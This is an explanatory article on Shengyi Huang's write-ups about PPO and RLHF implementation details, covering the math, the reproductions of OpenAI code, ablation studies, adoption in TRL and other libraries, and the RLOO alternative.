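# Shengyi Huang's implementation-details write-ups on PPO and RLHF: their influence and reception

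## The three write-ups and the method they share

Shengyi (Costa) Huang is a reinforcement learning researcher who studied game AI as a doctoral student at Drexel University and later worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open machine learning models and code. Between 2022 and 2024 he was first author of three write-ups on how to reproduce results published by OpenAI. OpenAI had obtained these results with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's preferences.

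All three write-ups list implementation details, which are choices in code that a paper's equations leave out or barely mention, such as the value of an optimizer constant or the token that pads a short text. Even when researchers publish their code, others may fail to reproduce the results because so much of what is in the code has never been described. Bales (2022), a colleague of Huang's who had watched him present the work, wrote in *Details of implementation of machine learning algorithms* that it reminded him of statistical sampling software, with "a billion tricks floating around".

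### PPO and RLHF

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of an environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ is the weights of the neural network that computes it. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself.

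Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The size of that surprise is the advantage, $\hat{A}_t$. The expectation comes from a second network, the value model or critic, which predicts future reward from each state. The usual estimate starts from the surprise at a single step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $V$ the critic's prediction and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. It then adds the surprises of later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ each time.

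The simplest methods of this family make one update from each batch of experience and then discard the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to pass over each batch several times. The trouble is that repeated updates on the same data often push the policy destructively far. Their remedy works on the probability ratio, the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data:

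$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

PPO maximizes the average over the batch of a clipped objective:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective for an action with a positive advantage rises as the action becomes more likely, until its probability reaches 1.2 times the old value, and then stays flat. For an action with a negative advantage, the objective rises as the action becomes less likely, until its probability falls to 0.8 times the old value. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If a bad action has become more likely, for instance, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the update can still correct the mistake.

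Schulman and colleagues tested the clipped objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clipped objective averaged 0.82. Variants that instead penalized the distance between the old and new policies averaged at most 0.74, and the version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. The clipped formula is still the common starting point, including for work that aims to replace it, such as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026).

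RLHF normally takes three steps, which Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on human demonstrations, for example summaries that people wrote. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model $r(x,y)$ to score an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Its loss on each pair is

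$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\right),$$

where $y_c$ is the answer people chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead. In the last step the policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and writes answers to prompts, and PPO trains it to raise the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\text{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

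The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. A program that does all this has to hold three or four models in memory, generate text and train at the same time, so many details can go wrong.

### What each write-up reproduces

In 2022, Shengyi Huang, Rousslan Dossa, Antonin Raffin, Anssi Kanervisto and Weixun Wang published *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* on the ICLR Blog Track, a venue for posts attached to a machine learning conference. The post covers PPO as OpenAI coded it in a public repository called baselines, and does not cover language models.

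*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) extended the write-ups to language models. Huang wrote it with Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra for Hugging Face's blog, and the ICLR 2024 blog track later included it. The three rebuilt the code that OpenAI had released with a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues on fine-tuning language models from human preferences. The original code depended on an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, and part of OpenAI's data had become corrupted or lost. The only machine they found that could run the code had eight 32-gigabyte V100 chips, and only Amazon rented it out, at about $31 an hour. Their version matched the original's learning curves on two style tasks, sentiment and descriptiveness. They left out summarization because training runs took almost four days and gave brittle results.

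In the 2024 paper, Huang and Michael Noukhovitch, with Arian Hosseini, Kashif Rasul, Weixun Wang and Lewis Tunstall, reproduced a 2020 OpenAI paper by Stiennon and colleagues on summarizing Reddit posts. They listed 25 implementation details, from the dataset to PPO, and the larger of their models outperformed the one OpenAI had released.

### From one version of the code to a matching curve

The 2022 post shows the method most fully. Huang, Dossa and colleagues first had to decide what counted as PPO, because OpenAI released its code in July 2017, rewrote it that November under the name ppo2, and kept revising it until January 2020. They collected the scores for three stages of the code. The first three columns cover Atari games, and the last three cover robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

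| Version | Breakout | Pong | BeamRider | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO paper, 2017 | 274.8 | 20.7 | 1590 | ~2250 | ~3000 | ~1750 |
| ppo2, 2018 revisions | 114.26 | 13.68 | 1299 | 2316 | 3425 | 1669 |
| ppo2, last revision, 2020 | 409.3 | 20.6 | 2628 | 2449 | 3142 | 2149 |

The PPO paper reports 274.8 points on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out a wall of bricks with a ball. The 2018 revision scored 114.26, and the last one averages about 409. A programmer whose own PPO scored 300 could not tell from these figures whether it was correct. Scores on Hopper, a simulated robot task, changed by less than a tenth over the same history. Many libraries published scores for robots and none for Atari, so a fault that showed only in the games could easily go unnoticed. The paper used an older version of the robot environments, so its robot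 scores are not perfectly comparable with the later ones, but this does not affect the Breakout figures.

"The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization" defines the last revision as the official PPO because it did well on both kinds of task, supported policies with memory and actions with several parts, and other people had already built on it. The libraries Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, whose developers matched its details closely, have reported scores of 398 and about 402 on Breakout.

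Then comes the list. Each entry links to the line or lines of code in question, explains what they do, and notes what earlier papers found about them. The 37 break down as follows:

- 13 core details, which apply to every task
- 9 for Atari games
- 9 for robotics tasks with continuous actions
- 5 for policies with an LSTM, a network that carries memory from one step to the next
- 1 for actions made of several discrete choices, such as a direction and a button

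Some entries, such as the clipped objective, are in the PPO paper, but a reader could not guess others from it. Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight updates, has a small constant called epsilon in a denominator. OpenAI's code sets it to 0.00001, a thousand times PyTorch's default, and the paper never mentions it. The function that initializes PPO's weights is in another algorithm's folder. One Atari entry is a few lines of code that press the fire button at the start of a game. Huang and his co-authors found no source for it in the literature, and they report anecdotally that nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where it had come from.

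Programmers commonly get the first core detail wrong. PPO runs $N$ copies of the environment in parallel for $M$ steps and learns from those $N \times M$ steps, whether or not any episode has finished. It uses the critic's prediction in place of the reward still to come. Waiting for whole episodes instead makes the program slower, and an episode of 100,000 steps would take far too much memory.

Working from the list, Huang and his coauthors reimplemented PPO in PyTorch, with one self-contained file per setting. The basic file has 322 lines. Changing about 40 lines gives the Atari version, and changing about 25 gives the robotics version. For each group of details after the core ones, they ran OpenAI's program and their own on three environments, with three random seeds each, and compared the learning curves. They report a close match in scores and in internal quantities such as the policy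 and value losses.

Huang, Dossa and colleagues copied behavior in OpenAI's code that they considered wrong. Most environments cut an episode off at a time limit, and a program should then estimate the reward the agent would have gone on to earn. OpenAI's code treats the cut-off as a real ending, and theirs does the same, though they point out the error. They departed from OpenAI's code on the number of parallel environments, using the paper's figure of eight instead of the number of processors in the computer.

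For people debugging their own PPO, the post offers several checks:

- **Seed everything.** Give both programs the same random seed and compare observations, then actions, then later quantities, until something differs. The authors found a bug of their own this way.
- **Look for a ratio of 1.** On the first minibatch of the first pass, the old and new policies are identical, so every probability ratio must equal 1. Any other value means that the program has failed to reconstruct the probabilities it sampled from.
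- **Watch the approximate KL divergence** between old and new policy. It generally stays below 0.02, and a much higher value usually means that a bug is making the policy change too fast.
- **Expect 400 points in Breakout.** Many public implementations fall short, and the authors take that as a sign of missing details.

The ratio check needs no reference program and takes seconds. It also works for language models, though developers must switch off dropout (the random disabling of parts of a network during training) for the ratio to start at 1. The Breakout threshold is narrower, testing little beyond agreement with the last revision of baselines. The PPO paper's score of 274.8 would fail it.

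The post also attributes the difficulty to the way software is usually organized. Libraries divide a program into modules, with the environment in one file, the agent in another and the networks in a third, so that developers can work on one part at a time. This is a problem for an algorithm whose behavior depends on dozens of small choices, because the choices are scattered across files. In a single file, a reader can see all of them, and if a new version scores higher, a line-by-line comparison of the two files shows every change that could be responsible. The drawback is duplicated code that is harder to maintain. The post recommends single files for researchers who modify algorithms, and good modular libraries for other uses.

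### Reproduction and ablation

Two groups had already examined OpenAI's code for a different purpose, to find out which details matter. Both used ablation, which means turning off or changing parts of a system and measuring the effect.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares PPO with its predecessor TRPO, which limits each update with an explicit constraint on the KL divergence and needs more computation. Researchers generally credited PPO's better scores to clipping. Engstrom and colleagues counted nine optimizations in the PPO code that its paper omits or barely describes. They had enough computing power to test four of them in every combination: clipping the critic's loss, scaling rewards, initializing the weights in a special way, and gradually lowering the learning rate. After tuning the learning rate for each of the 16 combinations,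 they trained agents on two simulated robots, with five seeds per combination. The last three optimizations each had a large effect, and agents needed them to reach the highest scores.

They then gave PPO's optimizations to TRPO and took them away from PPO:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with optimizations | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
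| TRPO with optimizations | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO with optimizations, no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

TRPO with the optimizations beats PPO without them on all three robots, and on Humanoid it also beats PPO with them. On Walker2d, adding or removing the optimizations changed the score by up to 557 points, while swapping the algorithm changed it by up to 242. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors searched for the best combination of optimizations for the version without clipping but used the fixed set from baselines for standard PPO.

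Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), at Google, studied a much wider range of choices in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They turned more than 50 choices into settings of one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They varied related settings together at random and kept all others at a good configuration, because choosing every setting at random produces agents that hardly learn, and varying one at a time misses interactions, such as the one between learning rate and minibatch size. They then measured how well the best agents did for each value of a setting.

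Shrinking the initial weights of the policy's last layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66%, although papers rarely mention initialization. Normalizing observations was crucial on every task except Hopper. Normalizing advantages within each minibatch, the seventh core detail in the 2022 post, made little difference. Rescaling the critic's outputs helped on four robots but clearly hurt performance on Walker2d, so such results may not carry over from one task to another.

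The two studies' results on clipping may be compatible, though they appear to disagree. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the plain policy gradient did worse than PPO's objective on every robot. But Engstrom and colleagues ran unclipped PPO with learning rates five to eight times lower than standard PPO's, and small steps probably have some of the same effect as clipping.

The critic's loss is where reproduction and ablation part ways. The PPO paper fits the critic by ordinary squared error. OpenAI's code instead uses

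$$L^V = \max\left[(V_\theta - V_{\text{targ}})^2,\ \left(\text{clip}(V_\theta, V_{\text{old}} - \epsilon, V_{\text{old}} + \epsilon) - V_{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right],$$

where $V_{\text{targ}}$ is the target and $V_{\text{old}}$ the critic's previous prediction. The loss is the larger of the plain error and the error of a prediction that may move only $\epsilon$ from the last one. Engstrom and colleagues found no evidence that this helps. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it hurts at every threshold they tried, and advise against it. Huang, Dossa and colleagues cite both results and keep the clipping anyway, because they set out to reproduce the original. The 2024 paper on summarization still has it switched on.

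That choice is reasonable, and it limits what a matching curve can prove. If the rebuilt program learns as the original did, the listed details together are sufficient to produce OpenAI's scores, at least on the environments tested and within the noise of three seeds. A match does not show that each detail is necessary. A copy without value-loss clipping might do as well, and on simulated robots perhaps better. "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization" does not present every entry as a requirement. It describes some of the choices as seemingly arbitrary and suggests trying alternatives.

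Ablation can show whether an implementation detail is necessary, but the 2022 post has no ablation to cite for most of the Atari details or any of the LSTM ones. Both studies tested only robot tasks. Ablation also requires a sound baseline. Before varying anything, Andrychowicz and colleagues confirmed that their program, configured like OpenAI's, performed about as well as the PPO paper reported.

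A reproduction comes closest to isolating a single cause when its results fail to match the original. Huang, Liu and von Werra recorded the data from a run of OpenAI's RLHF code and fed it to their own program. Their program's first updates were too large, and they traced this to a difference between the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of Adam.

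## How the details reached libraries and laboratory code

The influence of Huang's write-ups on other code is clearest in TRL, Hugging Face's open library for training language models with reinforcement learning and related methods. In *PPO Trainer*, the guide to the library's PPO program, Hugging Face cites the 2024 summarization paper as the basis of the implementation. It also lists four references: OpenAI's code for its 2019 and 2020 RLHF papers, and Huang's two write-ups on RLHF.

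### From the 2024 paper to TRL

To check their program, TRL's developers also reused the paper's fine-tuned model and reward model, both with about 1 billion parameters, and trained a policy for a million episodes. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the new policy had a win rate of 64.7%, compared with 33.0% for the fine-tuned model it started from. That is encouraging, but a single run at this size proves little, because when Huang and colleagues trained four policies of the same size, two ended up running words together without spaces, and the judge preferred those two policies' summaries to human ones less than 20% of the time.

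For a while, TRL included both the new program, under the name PPOv2, and an older PPO trainer. Version 0.12, released in late 2024, removed the older trainer and gave its name to the new one, according to the release notes, *Major and breaking changes*.

TRL's default settings largely match the paper's, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches the trainer that TRL removed, and most of its settings match as well:

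| Setting | 2024 paper | TRL default, 2026 | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | 0.0000015 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 at first, then adaptive |
| λ in the advantage estimate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clipping range, policy and critic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weight of the critic's loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
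| Reward whitening | optional | off | on |

Huang and his co-authors followed OpenAI's 2020 setup closely, apart from the learning rate, so anyone who started from OpenAI's work could arrive at similar numbers. The learning rate and the length of the answers are better evidence of their influence. OpenAI's reference summaries have at most 48 tokens under GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Under the tokenizer of Pythia, the family of open models that Huang and his co-authors trained, the maximum is 53. TRL's PPO program generates 53 tokens by default, a number that makes sense only for this dataset and these models.

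The paper keeps OpenAI's value for epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimizer, but TRL uses PyTorch's much smaller default.

Hugging Face was adopting the work of its own staff. Huang is one of TRL's listed authors, as are Leandro von Werra and Lewis Tunstall, who each co-wrote one of the RLHF write-ups. The checkpoints in TRL's test come from the account of CleanRL, the library of single-file programs that Huang started. Huang is also an author of Tülu 3, a set of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training code is public as Open Instruct. Stable-Baselines3 has a similar connection: one reader's notes on the 2022 post name Stable-Baselines as a library that refers to it, and Antonin Raffin, a co-author of the post, is one of the library's main developers. These ties make it easy to see how the details reached these projects, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders weighed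 the write-ups and chose to follow them.

### Four details and what breaks without them

GPT-2 has no padding token, because its developers joined texts end to end in pretraining and had nothing to pad. Fine-tuning usually needs one, since the texts in a batch differ in length, and programmers commonly reuse the EOS token, which marks the end of a text. But training code leaves padding out of the loss. If the two tokens are the same, it also leaves out the real EOS at the end of each example, so the model does not learn to stop, and Huang and colleagues report that it often keeps writing. Their code also reads the reward one position before the first padding token, where the EOS token should be. With a shared token, it would read the reward at the last word instead.

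OpenAI's 2019 code avoided the problem by padding with a token number outside the model's vocabulary. An older guide to TRL's PPO trainer, in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, set the padding token equal to EOS, which the 2024 paper advises against. The sample outputs in the current guide show an EOS token followed by separate padding tokens. In the reinforcement learning stage, the developers of verl, a training library from ByteDance, instead use a mask that excludes every token after EOS but keeps EOS itself.

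With dropout on, the same weights give a token slightly different probabilities on each pass, so PPO's ratio differs from 1 before the policy has changed, and clipping may respond to noise. The KL penalty, which also compares probabilities, becomes unreliable. Huang and his co-authors turn dropout off for PPO and, for consistency, in the two earlier stages. OpenAI had already reported in its 2019 paper that it trained the policy without dropout. verl's developers describe, in *Config Explaination*, an option for overriding a model's original configuration and give dropout as its main use. TRL's PPO settings include no switch for dropout, but the program records the average ratio, and Hugging Face tells users that this ratio should stay around 1.

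The third detail is to start the value model as a copy of the reward model, which already scores text. If the value model's predictions are bad, so are the advantages. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who teaches a course on RLHF, warns in *Lecture 4* that a poor start makes early training chaotic, and he calls this the cold-start problem. In the 2024 paper, a value model started from the reward model behaves like a reward model that gives a score at every token.

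OpenAI's 2019 code attached the value prediction to the policy and initialized that part's weights to zero, as Huang and colleagues recorded in 2023. OpenAI's 2020 summarization work introduced the practice of starting the value model as a copy of the reward model. Like OpenAI's 2019 code, TRL's old trainer merged the policy and the value model. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *OpenRLHF* that such a design cannot start its value model from a reward model. Their library, OpenRLHF, keeps the policy and value model separate and initializes the value model from the reward model. TRL's current trainer takes the value model and the reward model as separate inputs, so users can choose whether to start the value model from the reward model.

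The "EOS trick" in the 2024 paper gives a fixed score of −1 to every answer without an EOS token. The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at that token, so an answer without one has no valid score. Huang and his co-authors partly inferred the trick from OpenAI's released model, which always finished its summaries within the length limit. They suspected that OpenAI had reused a rule from its 2019 code, which gave −1 to any text without a period between tokens 16 and 24. The trick also discourages long answers, since a summary that runs past the limit gets −1.

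TRL has an option with the same name, but it subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score instead of replacing the score. The option is off by default, although Hugging Face recommends it and sets the penalty to 1 in its examples. Suppose a summary breaks off at a word where the reward model's output is −4.63, a value from one of the paper's examples. The paper's rule gives it −1, and TRL's gives it −5.63. If the output were 2, the paper's rule would still give −1, but TRL's would give 1, and the policy might learn to leave summaries unfinished. Outputs before the EOS token are almost always negative in the paper's models, so TRL's version probably works in most cases, but it still relies on a score the reward model was not trained to produce. Hu and colleagues' list of PPO tricks includes reading the reward only at the end-of-text token, but no penalty for answers that lack one.

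### Reward whitening

OpenAI's 2019 code also rescales rewards within each minibatch, a step known as whitening:

$$r' = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{\sqrt{\text{var}(r) + 10^{-8}}} + \bar{r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward. The formula scales the rewards to unit variance and then restores their mean. OpenAI also whitens the advantages, but shifts their mean to zero.

Huang and colleagues treated reward whitening as optional and trained policies with and without it. Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and had a lower win rate, but the difference largely disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length. GPT-3.5, which they used as the judge, generally rated PPO's longer summaries higher. The experiment can't show whether the judge is biased toward length or longer summaries really are better, so the result is weak evidence that whitening is harmful. It does show that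 a scaling rule that doesn't depend on length can still change how much a model writes.

TRL leaves reward whitening off by default. In verl, the standard advantage function for PPO whitens the advantages and leaves the rewards alone.

### Common ancestors

verl shows how easy it would be to give Huang too much credit. Its code includes an adaptive KL penalty that the 2023 write-up also describes. After each batch, the program changes the penalty's weight $\beta$:

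$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left[1 + \frac{n}{H}\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of steps taken and $H$ a fixed horizon. If the policy has moved further from its starting model than the target allows, $\beta$ rises, and the next batch pulls the policy back harder. Huang and colleagues copied this rule from OpenAI's 2019 code, where the target was 6 and the horizon 10,000. The version in verl is the same down to some of the variable names.

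Yet verl's developers cite OpenAI's 2019 paper for the rule. They credit TRL's PPO trainer for the functions that compute advantages and the clipped loss. The file carries a Hugging Face copyright notice from 2022, before either of the RLHF write-ups, and TRL already had an adaptive penalty in 2020. verl therefore most likely got these details from OpenAI through the old TRL trainer, rather than from Huang's lists. In a guide reproduced in nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, verl's developers recommend the original PPO paper and Spinning Up, OpenAI's reinforcement learning tutorial, for details of the algorithm.

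It is harder to tell whether OpenRLHF drew on Huang's write-ups. Weixun Wang co-wrote its paper and Huang's 2022 and 2024 write-ups. The OpenRLHF paper appeared two months after the 2024 write-up, and its 11 tricks include several that Huang and his co-authors also list, such as normalizing rewards and advantages. But Hu and colleagues credit the value model's starting point to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 work on training models to follow instructions. In their experiments, they also gave the value model a learning rate 18 times the policy's and passed over each batch once, whereas Huang and his co-authors used one learning rate throughout and four passes. Wang may well have carried ideas from one project to the other, but the shared tricks alone are not enough to show this.

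Zheng and colleagues (2023) raised the same concerns before Huang had written about language models. They examined how the parts of PPO affect RLHF, concluded that limiting how far the policy can move is the key to making PPO work, and proposed a more stable variant called PPO-max. They released their first report in July 2023, three months before Huang's first write-up on RLHF, though they could have drawn on the 2022 post. The subtitle of the workshop version, *Delve into PPO: Implementation Matters for Stable RLHF*, echoes the title of Engstrom and colleagues' 2020 study.

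The same caution applies to programming style. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) defends duplicated code and explicit implementations over shared abstractions, much as the 2022 post defends single files. It compares this approach to that of Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, which suggests that the style came from within Hugging Face rather than from CleanRL, although Huang co-authored TRL.

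### Teaching and citations

Lambert's course covers much of the same ground. He tells students that "the hardest bugs aren't math errors" and lists mistakes that let a program run while it learns the wrong thing, such as putting the reward at the wrong token or counting the prompt in the loss. He also adds to the 2022 post's check for a ratio of 1 on the first minibatch, warning that a ratio stuck near 1 afterwards can mean the program is using old probabilities as if they were current, in which case clipping never acts.

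In the 2023 write-up, Huang and colleagues thank Lambert, another of TRL's authors, for discussions, but the contents of his lecture are harder to trace to Huang. Lambert cites the InstructGPT convention for starting the value model from the reward model, and says Tülu 3 does the same. He gives 0.5 to 1.0 as the typical weight for the critic's loss, well above the 0.1 in the 2024 paper and in TRL.

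Old code can also remain in teaching material after a library has replaced it. The example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, published in June 2026, uses options that no longer exist in TRL's PPO settings, so it cannot run as printed with the current version of the library. The example turns on reward whitening and sets a KL target of 6, the value in OpenAI's 2019 code.

Citations measure influence unevenly because authors cite the write-ups for different purposes. The 2024 paper cites its two predecessors both for the general point that small details affect stability and for specific practices, such as disabling dropout and whitening advantages. TRL's developers used the 2024 paper as a source of code design and trained models. In a citation count, a remark that PPO is hard to get right has the same weight as a borrowed setting or checkpoint, though only the borrowing changes what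 a program does.

### PPO in TRL in 2026

TRL still offers PPO, but no longer as a main trainer. Hugging Face released version 1.0 in March 2026 and promised stability for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling, DPO (which trains directly on preference pairs), and two reinforcement learning methods, RLOO and GRPO. Both reinforcement learning methods work without a value model and compare several answers to the same prompt. In June, Hugging Face's *TRL* overview listed PPO in the experimental part of the library. In August, Hugging Face still warned that anything in that part may change or disappear in any release without notice.

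Hugging Face decides which methods to promote by weighing how much people use them against how much work they take to maintain. Its next candidates are KTO (another preference method) and several trainers for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. PPO is not among them. Lambert describes PPO, with its extra value model, as the most complex policy-gradient algorithm he covers in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

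TRL's popularity is therefore a poor guide to how many people run Huang's version of PPO. The library had 3 million downloads a month in March 2026, against about 102,000 for verl and 3,600 for OpenRLHF, but those figures cover every method in each library. LLaMA-Factory, a widely used fine-tuning toolkit, offers PPO only through TRL, and the TRL release its users install determines which trainer they get. In verl, the advantage estimate that PPO uses is one of 14 options.

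## The argument that PPO's complexity is unnecessary

Huang's write-ups help people implement PPO correctly. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at Cohere, a language-model company, asked whether fine-tuning language models requires PPO at all. They concluded that much simpler methods do better. They don't dispute that PPO's details are hard to get right, but if they are correct, many of those details belong to parts of the algorithm that could be removed.

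### Why a language model might not need PPO

PPO has a critic and a clipped objective because reinforcement learning agents often start from random weights, their rewards vary a lot, and one bad update can ruin the policy. A fine-tuned language model, by contrast, already writes sensible text. Ahmadian and colleagues found that after the first token of an answer, their Llama model put about 60% of the probability on a single token at each step, and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Because the probability was so concentrated, they expected the model's gradient estimates to be fairly stable, and tested whether PPO's safeguards still helped.

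Ahmadian and colleagues began with λ, which sets how much the advantage relies on the critic. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the reward that followed it minus the critic's prediction. At λ = 0, it is the one-step prediction error, which depends on the critic's estimate of all later reward. Lower values reduce the variance of the advantage estimate, but errors in the critic then bias it. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, each lower value of λ produced a lower reward. OpenAI used 0.95, and Huang kept that value.

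Clipping seemed to matter even less. For every combination of dataset and model, it affected less than 5% of the loss in a batch on average. Removing it from both the policy and the critic did no harm. Removing the probability ratio as well, with λ at 1, left the reward unchanged or slightly higher.

The 5% figure partly reflects the training setup, which took only two gradient steps on each batch. The ratio is always 1 on the first step, so clipping has no effect there. In their 2024 paper, Huang and his co-authors made four passes over each batch, which gives the policy more time to drift.

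The last part of the argument is that PPO doesn't need to treat every token as a separate action. The reward model scores only the finished answer, and until then the only reward is the KL penalty. Adding a token to a text also has a completely predictable result, unlike moving a robot's leg. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore treat the prompt as the only state and the whole answer as a single action, which leaves no intermediate states whose value a critic would need to predict.

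### REINFORCE and RLOO

Without those parts, what remains is REINFORCE, a method from 1992. It changes the policy's weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward after the KL penalty and $b$ is a baseline. Answers that beat the baseline become more likely. The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training, but this ignores the fact that some prompts are harder than others.

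RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, deals with this by sampling $k$ answers to each prompt. The baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x,y_j)\right]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Kool and colleagues had proposed this estimator in 2019. Suppose four answers to one prompt earn rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8:

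| Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 2 | 4.67 | −2.67 |
| 5 | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 5.33 |

The advantages add up to zero, so the method makes some answers more likely and others less likely even when all four rewards are high. Leaving an answer's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimate unbiased. Subtracting the group's mean, which is 4, and multiplying by $k/(k-1)$ gives the same advantages. With only two answers, RLOO raises the probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards.

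Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including tokens that made the answer worse. A good critic could in principle identify those tokens. Experiments would have to show whether that justifies keeping a fourth model in memory.

### The reported win rates

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on TL;DR, the Reddit summaries that Huang and his co-authors also used, and on HH, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on both datasets and Llama only on HH. They used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with reference summaries for TL;DR and with the answers people had preferred for HH.

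| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, average-reward baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

*Back to Basics* uses "vanilla policy gradient" to mean PPO with λ = 1 and neither clipping nor the ratio. This method still has a critic and treats each token as an action, so comparing it with REINFORCE gives the best test of whether those two features help. REINFORCE is ahead by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, so removing the critic did not hurt performance in these experiments. That is good evidence for the central claim, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone tuned PPO.

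RLOO achieves its larger lead by sampling several answers to each prompt, which Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge takes more time. They also relied on GPT-4's preferences without checking them against human preferences, and they did not study over-optimization, in which a policy earns higher scores from the reward model while its answers get worse.

### RLOO on top of Huang's PPO code

Huang's write-ups had no visible part in this argument. In the February 2024 version of their paper, Ahmadian and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues for the difficulty of tuning PPO, but they cite none of the three write-ups, and neither does the version in the ACL proceedings that August. The ACL version cites TRL and Zephyr, a Hugging Face chat model, and Huang is an author of both, but neither citation concerns his lists of details.

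Huang later contributed RLOO to the TRL library, according to Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*. Hugging Face announced the trainer in June 2024 in *Putting RL back in RLHF*, which thanks Arash Ahmadian, the leading critic of PPO, for the code that computes the advantages. The announcement also cites the 2022 post, along with Engstrom and colleagues, on how hard PPO's details are to get right.

Most of that program was Huang's PPO. According to Hugging Face, the bulk of the RLOO trainer came from TRL's new PPO trainer, which in turn followed the 2024 summarization paper. It even kept PPO's loss. This works because the gradient of the probability ratio is

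$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \rho\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

When the ratio $\rho$ is 1, as it is on the first update, PPO's policy gradient equals REINFORCE's. With one update per batch, the two methods therefore make the same policy update if they use the same advantages.

Switching to RLOO removes the critic and the details of initializing it and clipping its loss, but the details of padding, the EOS token and the KL penalty remain. Hugging Face recommended the EOS trick for RLOO too, and TRL's implementation of the trick at the time still matched the one in Huang's paper.

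Hugging Face reported that RLOO used 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO. RLOO also ran twice as fast with 1-billion-parameter models and up to three times as fast with 6.9-billion-parameter models.

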